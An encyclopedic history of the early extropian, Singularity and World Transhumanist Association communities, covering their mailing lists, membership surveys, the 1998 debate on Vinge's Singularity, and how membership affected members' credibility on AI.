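# The early transhumanist and Singularity communities: who joined, and how membership affected credibility on AI

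## The communities and the question of who counts as an expert

The early transhumanist and Singularity communities were a handful of overlapping groups, most of them online, that formed from the late 1980s onward around the prospect of radical technological change. Their members discussed longer lives, machines that build things atom by atom, and artificial intelligence beyond the human level, when few academic researchers treated such AI as a practical question. Several members later founded institutes and websites that helped turn AI safety into a field of research. People disagreed from the start about how much weight the early claims deserved, partly because nobody could say what would make someone an expert on them.

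### The movements and their names

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body and mind. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957, but he meant "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The modern sense, in which people might no longer be human, comes from Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California. In 1990 he described transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* explains that posthumans would have overcome the biological, neurological and psychological limits that evolution built into people, including ageing.

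Extropians were More's followers. More and a fellow graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, adopted the word "extropy" in 1988 as the opposite of entropy, a metaphor for intelligence, vitality and the capacity to improve. Their outlook was optimistic and, at first, plainly libertarian. One of their five principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that free markets produce order and the state gets in the way, which *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) traces to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand. More later replaced that principle with a milder one, "open society". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) calls extropianism one "brand" of transhumanist thinking.

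The Singularity is a predicted break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual task. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human minds far behind. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

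The word "Singularity" soon covered more than one idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, later sorted the discussion into three schools. The first expects technological change to keep accelerating along a predictable curve, the second holds that nobody can foresee what happens after superior minds arrive, and the third follows I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines. The Extropy Institute's FAQ acknowledged that many transhumanists accepted none of these ideas.

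The meaning of "Singularitarian" also changed. An extropian who went by the name Mark Plus coined it for a person who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it to mean someone who acts to make a Singularity more likely. He also graded the commitment, with helping when an opportunity turns up counting for 25 percent, seeking opportunities out for 50, and full-scale planning for 80. The looser usage later returned, and LessWrong's wiki page *Singularitarianism* records that some writers apply the label to anyone who predicts a Singularity. The activist sense, in which a Singularitarian expects a Singularity and works to bring it about or make it go well, fits the history of these groups better.

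### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* magazine |
| 1991 | The Extropians email list opens |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, both philosophers, found the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky launches the Singularitarian mailing list |
| February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), Yudkowsky's list for the most radical ideas about future technology |
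| July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes; in November the economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias |
| 2008 | The WTA takes the name Humanity+ |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts the website LessWrong, using his posts from Overcoming Bias as seed material |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |

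The magazine's first print run was 50 copies, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. The email list reached far more people. Thousands subscribed over its first decade, most of whom never met another extropian in person. The WTA grew out of dissatisfaction with the extropian community. European sympathisers in particular cared less for free-market doctrine, and Bostrom and Pearce wanted an organisation open to people of all political views. By 2005 the WTA had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

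These groups existed at the same time and shared many members. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky posted his "Plan to Singularity" to the Singularitarian list, the Extropians list and a third transhumanist list, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Sabine Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute, also served on an advisory team of the Extropy Institute. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, the computer scientist Hal Finney and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg among the early contributors to Overcoming Bias. Bostrom remembers Hanson, Finney and Sandberg as regulars of the transhumanist scene in the mid-1990s. A reader who discovered LessWrong in 2009 was therefore encountering a conversation that some of its participants had kept up for fifteen years, now with a new name and a new emphasis on clear thinking.

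Accounts of the dates differ slightly. *Next Steps* (2006), Extropy Institute's closing letter, says the institute was founded in 1990, Bostrom and Hughes both say 1992, and the institute's FAQ says 1988. Hughes says Bostrom organised the WTA in 1997, a year earlier than Bostrom does. These differences matter less than the fact that participants wrote the histories. Bostrom co-founded the WTA, Hughes became its secretary, and José Cordeiro, whose retrospective, *The Principles of Extropy*, covers the same ground, had been a director of both organisations. Their names and dates are mostly reliable, but their judgements need more care. When Bostrom writes that the best of the email discussions were far ahead of printed books and journals, he is praising a group he belonged to.

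### Why nobody could settle who was an expert

The central claims concerned machines that did not exist, which made them hard to test. Vinge's forecast, unlike most, had a deadline, but a reader in 1993 would have had to wait until 2023 to check it. Some enthusiasts joked about this problem. Ralph Merkle, an advocate of cryonics (preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them), said that the proper trial would be to freeze a group of patients, wait 150 years and see how many could be revived.

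When a claim could not be tested, even a first-rate credential might not settle the argument. Eric Drexler had proposed in 1986 that engineers could one day build "assemblers", machines that put objects together atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that non-biological assemblers were impossible. It is hard to think of anyone better qualified to judge. Yet in 2005 Bostrom judged that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, and that the difficulty of building assemblers and the time it would take were "very difficult to settle in advance". Bostrom sympathised with Drexler's side, and a chemist might have answered that the burden of proof lay with the person proposing the machine, though that too was in dispute.

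Expertise on superhuman AI was also hard to establish because no degree covered the subject. A doctorate in computer science showed that its holder understood the systems of the day, but it was much weaker evidence that they could predict when machines would overtake people. Many early AI researchers had been far too optimistic about timing. The question also involved neuroscience, economics and philosophy. An AI researcher could reasonably object that a mailing-list theorist had never built anything, and the theorist could just as reasonably reply that building a chess program didn't teach anyone how a mind smarter than its makers would behave.

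Members of the WTA tried to fill this gap. Its founders wanted a form of transhumanism that was "academically respectable" and free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Academics in the group set up a journal and, as Hughes reports, worked to have transhumanism recognized as a discipline. This goal was fairly plausible, because institutions can create a credential before anyone has shown that its holders get the answers right. Bioethics, for example, had brought together theologians, lawyers, doctors and philosophers without a clear shared method, and in Bostrom's telling it flourished anyway because hospitals, medical schools and governments had a use for it.

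The people who had thought longest about superhuman AI were often those who believed it was coming, and a person who found the idea silly in 1998 had little reason to spend years on the Extropians list. Long study may have convinced these people, which would make their agreement evidence for their view, but if they studied the subject because they were already convinced, their agreement mostly reflects who chose to take part. Both could be true of the same person, and counting the believers among the well-read cannot separate the two explanations.

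### Credential, standing and boundary-work

Sociologists distinguish between credentials and standing. A *credential* is a sign of expertise given by an outside institution, such as the teaching post that Bostrom held at Yale in 2001. *Standing* is the weight a person's word carries inside a community, whatever their credentials. Sandberg, for example, was still a neuroscience student in Sweden when he contributed major parts of the WTA's founding FAQ, and Bostrom called him a "walking encyclopedia". Standing can be well earned, but it is hard for outsiders to see and even harder for them to tell apart from popularity.

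*Boundary-work* is the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for efforts to draw the line between real experts and others. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that distinguishes science from non-science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it. His leading case is the physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain against two rivals. One was the clergy, who claimed authority over nature; officials even called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall backed a proposed experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and researchers would compare its death rates before and after. The other rival was engineers, because many Britons credited the steam engine to self-educated craftsmen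 and saw no need to pay for laboratories. Gieryn argues that scientists could present their work as practical or theoretical, pure or applied, and chose whichever description best distinguished them from the competitor they faced.

Transhumanists also did boundary-work. Yudkowsky insisted that a Singularity must come about through technology, not magic or destiny. He wanted fellow Singularitarians to regard anyone who said otherwise as a "poser", because going public would attract "a lot of loonies". Critics, however, classed the whole subject with religion. Calling a claim boundary-work does not refute it. Tyndall had a professional interest in weakening the clergy's authority, but that has no bearing on whether prayer cured cattle.

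Robert Merton's 1972 essay on insiders and outsiders is about who can understand a group. According to the Insider doctrine, only members can truly know it; according to the Outsider doctrine, only non-members can see it without prejudice. Merton rejected both as general rules and thought that each position had its own blind spots. In January 2002, two insiders disagreed about how to describe transhumanism. Hughes, a left-leaning critic within the movement, had circulated an abstract saying that it grew out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture". Natasha Vita-More, a leading extropian, called the sentence incorrect in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (Vita-More, 2002) and pointed to the movement's international roots, beginning with the futurist FM-2030, who was born in Belgium to an Iranian family. Since both were members, a reader could not use membership alone to decide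 whose description to trust. Their accounts were also partly compatible, since a movement can have cosmopolitan founders and a narrow following.

In work published from 2002 on, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field. People with *interactional expertise* can discuss it fluently with those who do, as Collins learned to do with gravitational-wave physicists without being able to build a detector. Under this scheme a serious amateur deserves some credit, because such fluency takes years to acquire and specialists can test it in conversation. The scheme was hard to apply to superhuman AI. A list member might become fluent in the neural networks of the day, and a working researcher could catch the mistakes, but no one had built a superhuman machine, so no practitioners could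 test anyone's fluency on the subject.

An *epistemic community* is a network of people who share methods, beliefs and standards of evidence, and whose advice on a subject carries weight. The usual example is the atmospheric scientists whose agreement about chlorofluorocarbons helped persuade governments to sign the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987. Members of the Extropians and SL4 shared many beliefs, but almost no one asked for their advice. Two decades later, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues could apply the term to AI safety.

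A *selection effect* is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what membership does to people. For example, *Extropy* promoted libertarian politics from its first issue, so a high share of libertarians among its readers is not evidence that thinking about the future makes people libertarian. In a *self-selected survey*, people choose whether to respond, so the results may not hold for the whole group. In a poll of extropians in early 2002, only 21 percent expected no single breakthrough or upheaval that would reshape humanity's future, but those who replied may have been the most enthusiastic.

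### Holding a view, being believed and being right

Three questions about these communities are easy to confuse but need different evidence: who holds a view, who is believed, and whether the view is right. Membership records and surveys help show who holds a view. Grants, invitations, citations and deference in argument show who is believed. Whether the view is right has to be judged from the arguments for it and, eventually, from what happens.

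In a single paragraph, Hughes grants that belief in the Singularity is unusual among millenarian movements in resting on rational argument about measurable trends, then explains its popularity by its appeal to alienated and relatively powerless technology enthusiasts, as a kind of "techno-Rapture". This may be a sound account of who joined, but it doesn't settle whether the argument about the trends is correct. People can also make the opposite mistake, concluding from a forecast that came true that everyone should have believed the forecaster. A person can be right by luck, or right about the event and wrong about the reasons, and an outsider who withheld belief in 2000 may have correctly judged the evidence available then.

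## The Extropians mailing list

The Extropians list grew out of *Extropy*, the magazine that More and Morrow had begun in 1988. Perry Metzger started the list in 1991 and, as More recalled, soon turned it over to others. For its first five years, the people running it treated everything on it as private. In August 1996, a subscriber named Tim Freeman asked why they had. He suggested one advantage was that people could speak without their views getting back to an employer, and More agreed that this had been a consideration. By then More and his colleagues had dropped the rule, and a public archive was growing.

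Hal Finney later regretted the list's early "quasi-secrecy" because much of the first discussion had been lost. CryptoCoinsNews quotes him calling that discussion among the most dynamic exchanges its participants had ever known. Nobody can now check that judgement, because the public archive begins in the summer of 1996.

### How people joined, and how many

People could join the list by sending a one-line email. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a notice for newcomers, declared the institute open to everyone who shared its goals and "not just professional scientists". Paid membership of the institute was separate and cost $30 a year in the United States. Members received a newsletter and cheaper conference tickets.

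Many members met the extropians through cryonics. One was Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films and, after a car crash, signed up to have her body frozen. Other members were also on the Cypherpunks mailing list, which began in October 1992 and covered cryptography and privacy. Press coverage brought in more people.

In May 1998 More divided the list. *Extropians list to become two lists* (More, 1998) promised that the open list would remain open to every topic and to anyone, including "anti-Extropian" subscribers. A second list, Extropians-Select, was for paying members who wanted to discuss ideas in depth without arguing over basic values. Joining Select therefore meant paying a fee and accepting the group's premises, but it did not require members to show any knowledge of the subjects discussed.

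Estimates of the list's size differ because they count different things. Hughes's "thousands of subscribers" covers a whole decade. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list.

Traffic on the list rose and fell sharply. Timothy May, a leading Cypherpunk, had been one of the most active extropians until he left around the start of 1994. May (1996) recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* that the Extropians had out-posted the Cypherpunks for most of 1993. By the summer of 1994 the list was nearly silent, with 24 messages from 21 posters between 23 May and 3 June. Wilson (1994) forwarded these figures to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, with a joke about how quiet the list had become since Timothy May left.

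The list carried about 16 messages a day in January 1996, judging by a message from Hanson numbered 96-1-441, which suggests about 440 messages so far that month. Three days after Hanson's message, May wrote that he had heard traffic was below one message a day, which was almost certainly wrong. The pace later increased, and *Extropians By Subject*, an index to the archive, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 a day.

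The list continued after the Extropy Institute closed. On 3 May 2006, *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) announced to subscribers that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because its mission was "essentially completed". Money had also been short from the beginning. McClellan found the institute "just scraping by" in 1995, and its office was an upstairs room in More's apartment. The discussion had already moved to a new platform after technical trouble with the old one, and Adrian Tymes, who posted on both, remembers most of the frequent posters moving too. Including messages posted after the move, the archive holds about 256,000 messages from over twenty years.

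### Who posted, and who only lent a name

The regular posters included academics, programmers and writers. Hanson posted from the California Institute of Technology in 1996 and from Berkeley, where he was a health-policy scholar, in 1998. Timothy Bates was in the psychology department at Macquarie University in Sydney. Patrick Wilken edited *PSYCHE*, a journal of consciousness research, and Damien Broderick was an Australian science-fiction writer. Romana Machado fixed bugs in Apple's Newton hand-held computer and had released a free program for hiding messages inside other data. List members called her Mistress Romana because of what she described as her "rather dominant attitude in argument".

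The 1994 statistics give a rough indication of how academic the group was. They rank the ten busiest posters by number of messages and the ten busiest by volume. Thirteen addresses appear in these rankings, excluding the list's own administrative address, and four of them are at universities. A university address is weak evidence that its owner was an academic, though, since students had university accounts too. One of the four belonged to More, who was finishing his doctorate.

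Claims that famous people were members need more care. Wikipedia's list of notable members, which the archive's programmer repeats, includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Drexler spoke at the institute's first conference, and Minsky gave the keynote speech at the second, in 1995. Goertzel counted Minsky, Drexler and Kurzweil among the well-known names behind the movement. Speaking at a conference is good evidence of sympathy, or at least interest, but it doesn't show that a person argued on the list. Even Vinge, whose idea members debated for two weeks in 1998, took part by having Hanson forward his messages.

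This matters for credibility because the famous names had credentials that most subscribers lacked. A newcomer who read that Minsky was an extropian might reasonably have thought more highly of the whole list, including posts Minsky never saw.

In 1993 members also set up the Hawthorne Exchange, a market in reputations, to measure one another's standing directly. According to the blog Moneyness (2017), traders could buy units in people such as May and Nick Szabo, both prominent Cypherpunks. May's *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997) says the exchange also listed topics and specific claims about the future, with prices in a currency called thornes. Events could eventually settle a dated claim, but it is much less clear what could settle the value of a share in May, so its price mostly reflected what other members thought of him. The list also tried ratings for posters and quotas on how much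 each could write, which May judged "cures that were worse than the problem".

### Hanson's personality poll

Hanson wondered why these people in particular found the ideas convincing. In January 1996 he asked subscribers for their birth order and their type on the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people by four pairs of letters: extravert or introvert (E/I), sensing or intuitive (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F) and judging or perceiving (J/P). Hanson (1996), in *How many ENTP here?*, reported 16 responses:

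| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Birth order | 7 first-born, 7 not |
| Extravert or introvert | 7 E, 6 I |
| Perceiving or judging | 9 P, 4 J |
| The two middle letters | all NT |

The splits add up to 14, 13 and 13, so some people answered only part of the question. Hanson concluded that extropians were typically first-born and NTP, though the first-born and P tendencies were weaker than the N and T tendencies.

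The birth-order result shows almost nothing, because Hanson found that half were first-born, the same share as among all children in two-child families. Later surveys of LessWrong readers covered birth order with far larger samples. The nine-to-four lean towards P is also weak, since thirteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time. When another member ran a larger discussion of the same test in November 1998, J came out ahead of P. This surprised Paul Hughes (1998, *Personality Types*), who had expected people like himself to suspend judgement.

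The run of NTs is harder to explain by chance. Even if a quarter of the population were NT, thirteen in a row would be extremely unlikely in a random sample. But the sixteen chose to reply, out of several hundred people on the list, and those who enjoy such tests may have been the most likely to do so. Scott Badger suspected a similar bias in replies about birth order in 1998, writing that he was starting to think only first-borns were responding.

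Kathryn Aegis made the best objection during the 1998 discussion. She thought members were drawing sweeping conclusions from a tiny sample, and that the list probably didn't represent the institute's membership. Aegis wrote that the data showed only that NT types tended to gather on internet mailing lists. A list for model-railway enthusiasts might have produced the same result. One member also pointed out that psychologists generally thought little of the test itself. Bates offered to pay for a better questionnaire, the NEO PI-R, if about a hundred people were interested.

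Hanson thought these personality types would be drawn to an optimistic, individualistic group with an in-your-face manner. "This doesn't make us any less right", he added, but it helped explain why so many outsiders didn't find the extropians obviously right.

Hanson returned to the subject that July, after More posted the Extropian Principles and described them as attitudes that members held in common. Hanson wasn't sure that they did. He guessed that members mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. To find out, he proposed asking extropians and a control group the same questions about personality, birth order and More's principles, then using statistics to find which answers best predicted whether someone was an extropian. This would have dealt with the objection Aegis raised two years later, provided that the control group also came from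 the internet.

More was interested but wanted to widen the appeal of the ideas. He called birth order "a terribly blunt instrument" and worried that a search for simple predictors would lead the movement to recruit only people who already thought alike. Hanson replied, "We have different goals here." If most members, himself included, turned out not to be attracted to one of More's principles, he had no interest in making it more popular. When More asked whether he was offering to run the survey, Hanson said not all by himself, at least not now.

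More's worry was sensible for someone running a movement, but an outsider weighing the members' agreement needed an answer to Hanson's question first.

### The debate on Vinge's Singularity, September 1998

Hanson thought the list's conversations wandered too much to examine any idea closely, so in 1998 he chose one idea, the Singularity, and asked Vinge, who had made it famous, to defend it. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them in writing, and for two weeks from 6 September anyone on the list could join in. The commentators included the philosophers Bostrom and More, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the novelist David Brin.

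*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves fifteen of the messages. Hanson challenged Vinge's claim, as he read it, that progress gets faster as the processors behind it do. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the only processor, the human brain, ran at the same rate, and that it had hardly accelerated over the past century even though computers had become vastly faster. Finney answered that computers might still make up too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, but could dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

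The closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth, in Hanson's view, was an older essay by Yudkowsky. It imagined computers as capable as human researchers, working on faster computers. They take two years to double their speed. Since they now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

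and infinitely many doublings fit into it.

Hanson objected that the model seemed to assume the doubling time would shrink in proportion to the amount of thinking devoted to the problem. But the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a proportional drop in the doubling time for computer hardware, and no one would expect that time to halve if the industry hired twice as many researchers next year.

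Yudkowsky gave up the scenario as a forecast, writing that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe "a plausible situation". He kept the conclusion but supported it differently. He relied on Drexler, "who has a Ph.D. in nanotechnology and understands all the molecular physics", for the claim about fast hardware, and on his own judgment for the claim about intelligence. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a machine of more than human scientific ability within five years. He explained why he believed that the Singularity would happen: "Because I, personally, think I can do it".

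Yudkowsky, who had no degree, cited someone else's doctorate in the field where he called himself an amateur. In the other field he cited his own confidence, which other members couldn't check, and he never got the Manhattan Project. He recognized the general problem in a parody of the debate, written in the style of the King James Bible. In it the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" named Yudkowsky, and "each of them placed confidence in their own field above all others".

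Vinge meanwhile reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when the changes would come and how fast, but would not elaborate on them or defend them.

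Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he would settle for a consensus that Vinge hadn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Both had a point, since a claim can be sound even if its author defends it badly, but critics can't test a claim that changes with each defender.

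On this evidence, a member could win an exchange on the list with an explicit model and some historical data. Yudkowsky withdrew his scenario because Hanson showed what it assumed, and neither man's degrees played a part. But winning an exchange didn't necessarily change anyone's conclusion. Mitchell Porter ended one thread by announcing that he had flipped a coin to settle the outstanding questions.

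*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted eight of the invited comments from the debate as a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, a book from an academic publisher. More and Vita-More edited the book, so members of the community helped turn a mailing-list discussion into a more respectable, citable publication.

### Portraits by outsiders and dissenters

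The list first reached a wide public in October 1994, when *Wired* magazine published an article by the journalist Ed Regis, who had attended the institute's first conference in Sunnyvale, California. By Hughes's account, the article greatly raised the group's visibility. More told Regis that he had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder "to keep moving forward". The publicity brought recruits, but also critics, including Paulina Borsook, another *Wired* contributor, who accused the extropians of selfishness, elitism and escapism, and Mark Dery, who accused them of loathing the body.

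McClellan's *Observer* article carried the word "cult" above its first paragraph, and he joked about the extropians' special handshake. But he didn't think the ideas were confined to the fringe, because he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ones. A later *Wired* article called extropians "techno-believers with boundless faith in science's power", and at least one list subscriber, Robert Owen, had no objection to the description.

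Goertzel, an AI researcher who had argued with several leading extropians, wrote a harsher portrait in 2000. He compared their outlook to a religion and said its "crisp certainties" offered relief from the confusion of ordinary life. His main example was his friend Sasha Chislenko, a gifted programmer who had designed recommendation software at the company Firefly and who killed himself that year. Goertzel warned against generalizing about the psychology of extropians from one man, but said he found it attractive to do so. Since he knew only one extropian well, and More struck him as quite different, his account is better evidence about Chislenko than about the list.

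Goertzel's other complaint is based on a public statement by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a prominent extropian. Moravec had told Dery that the social consequences of intelligent robots were "largely irrelevant", because people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel found this chilling and hard to reconcile with More's talk of benevolence, but he acknowledged that the movement had no orthodoxy and that Moravec and More disagreed.

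Hughes was more concerned with the people who had left. Some women had quit the list over what they called its adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. In the poll of early 2002, more than 80 percent of extropians were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 percent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. The respondents were self-selected, but Hughes thought a casual look at the list's traffic confirmed the finding about politics. He warned that a reputation as an "elitist, kooky cult" could keep mainstream companies from backing the group's campaigns.

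More remembers its influence very differently. In a 2023 reply printed in the newsletter Roots of Progress, he disputed the charge that the extropians had disbanded without achieving much, saying that people from the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural networks. Finney and Szabo did matter to the history of digital money, but Bitcoin's creator used a pseudonym and remains unidentified. The claim about AI is even weaker. Minsky was famous in the field decades before *Extropy* existed, so his work can hardly count as a product of the list.

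### Bostrom's email

Past membership could also be damaging. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom, by then an Oxford professor and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, published an email he had sent to the list 26 years earlier. He had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported that, in a thread about offensive styles of communication, he had written that he believed the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" was true, and had used a racial slur.

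In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and repudiated it completely. He wrote that it had not represented his views even when he sent it, and that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He described unequal access to education, nutrition and health care as deeply unfair. He said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others.

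That last answer did Bostrom the most harm among people who might have been expected to support him. He was an intellectual leader for many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the movement's forum, the writer suspected that he might still hold the old views to some degree and thought he was mainly trying to limit the damage to himself. Oxford, however, investigated and concluded on 10 August 2023 that the apology was sincere, telling him, "We do not consider you to be a racist". Bostrom himself selected these passages and added them to his apology.

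Some reporters extended the criticism to Bostrom's ideas. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email with criticism of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority. The connection is fair for some of his work. He had written about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's inherited abilities might decline, and critics had already called this eugenicist. What he once wrote about race and intelligence is relevant to those passages. His arguments about superhuman machines don't depend on any claim about race, so the email is not evidence for or against them.

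Bostrom's email could still affect how far people trusted him to lead a field or advise a government, roles that require good character and judgement as well as good arguments. Which members faced this kind of scrutiny depended partly on chance. Bostrom wrote his email in 1996, the year the list opened its archive, while members who had posted only in the private years left much less for anyone to find.

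## The membership surveys of the World Transhumanist Association

Hanson's proposed survey would have put the same questions to extropians and a control group. The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) later polled its members three times between 2003 and 2007 about their politics, religion and expectations of the future, but it did not survey a control group.

### How the association differed from the Extropy Institute

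The WTA's founders were less libertarian than More and worried more than he did about the harm technology might do. Their Transhumanist Declaration warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could end intelligent life, and it committed them to the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds. The accompanying FAQ said that if only the rich could afford to become more intelligent, a society that found this unacceptable could redistribute wealth and might even provide genetic enhancement through social security. More and other leading extropians contributed to these documents, but Hughes thought the strongest influences were Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce and Kathryn Aegis, the list member who had objected to drawing sweeping conclusions from small personality polls.

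The association also had a stronger base outside the United States. According to SourceWatch's *Humanity+*, the association's first four conferences took place in the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and Germany, and a later one in Venezuela. The conferences were small, though, and the one in Toronto in 2004 drew about 125 people.

In January 2002 the WTA introduced dues of $25, or $10 for students, the unemployed, the retired and people in developing countries. Hughes explained in *WTA Officers and Membership* (2002) that paying members could take part in governing the association, while anyone could join its public email lists for free. Two months later the WTA had 1,500 "basic members". *WTA changes its image* (2008) records that in July 2008 the board asked paying members to ratify its plan to trade as "Humanity Plus".

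Yudkowsky sat on the board alongside Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce and Sandberg. He expected an elected board to reflect the members better than the Extropy Institute or his own Singularity Institute did. But in *WTA anti-Transhumanist Views?*, Yudkowsky (2002) also wrote, with Hughes's opinions in mind, that he would leave if the association's position papers started describing the Singularity as "passivist millennialism". The WTA's leaders therefore disagreed about the Singularity before anyone had surveyed the members.

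### Who answered

Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that more than 1,100 members responded to the first two surveys. He dates these surveys to 2004 and 2005, but elsewhere he gives 2003 for the earlier one. About 45 percent of the respondents lived in the United States, roughly the same share as in the whole membership. This similarity is a useful check on geography, but it can't show whether respondents were more committed than other members. Even if nobody answered twice, well over half of the roughly 3,000 members never replied.

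On religion, 62 percent chose a secular description, most often "atheist", and 24 percent called themselves religious or spiritual. The remaining 14 percent chose none of the options or didn't know. Such shares depended heavily on where an organisation recruited. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that 77 percent of its members were theists, although all of them supported the Transhumanist Declaration. The association had 120 members, about 40 percent of them in Utah.

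Politics was a sore subject. Some critics called the WTA socialist, and Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered them on the Extropians' own list by publishing the members' replies. Added up under his headings, they were:

| Political group | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, including libertarian socialists and left anarchists | 14% | 17% |
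| Progressives, including Greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America and had an obvious stake in the argument, but his figures support him. In 2005, the left made up 38 percent of respondents, counting everyone from US-style liberals to communists, while libertarians made up 22 percent. The comparison depends partly on how he grouped respondents. Without the European liberals, for example, the libertarian share falls to 15 percent.

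The WTA's respondents were less libertarian than the extropians under any reasonable grouping of the political categories. Even with left anarchists and libertarian socialists added to Hughes's libertarians, the total is only 32 percent of WTA respondents in either year, compared with 56 percent for libertarians and anarchists in the 2002 extropian poll. The WTA was a politically broader organisation and had attracted a broader membership, or at least a broader set of respondents.

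The WTA had attracted few women. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that 90 percent of respondents to the WTA's third survey, released on 15 January 2008, were male. Two later surveys of the wider movement produced nearly the same figure. The Terasem survey of July 2012, named after the transhumanist nonprofit that paid for it, received 818 responses, 90 percent of them from men (Pellissier, 2012, *Transhumanists*). In 2013, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) surveyed its readers and received more than 400 replies. Nearly half came from self-described "technoprogressives", who mostly combined transhumanism with left-leaning politics, and 91 percent of that group were male.

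The Terasem respondents were also young, with about 55 percent under 30, much as in the extropian poll ten years earlier. About 56 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and another 27 percent had attended college without graduating. The technoprogressives in the IEET's survey had more formal education, with 84 percent holding a degree and half holding a master's, doctorate or professional qualification. Readers of a policy institute's website may simply have been older or more academic than people who heard about a survey on Facebook.

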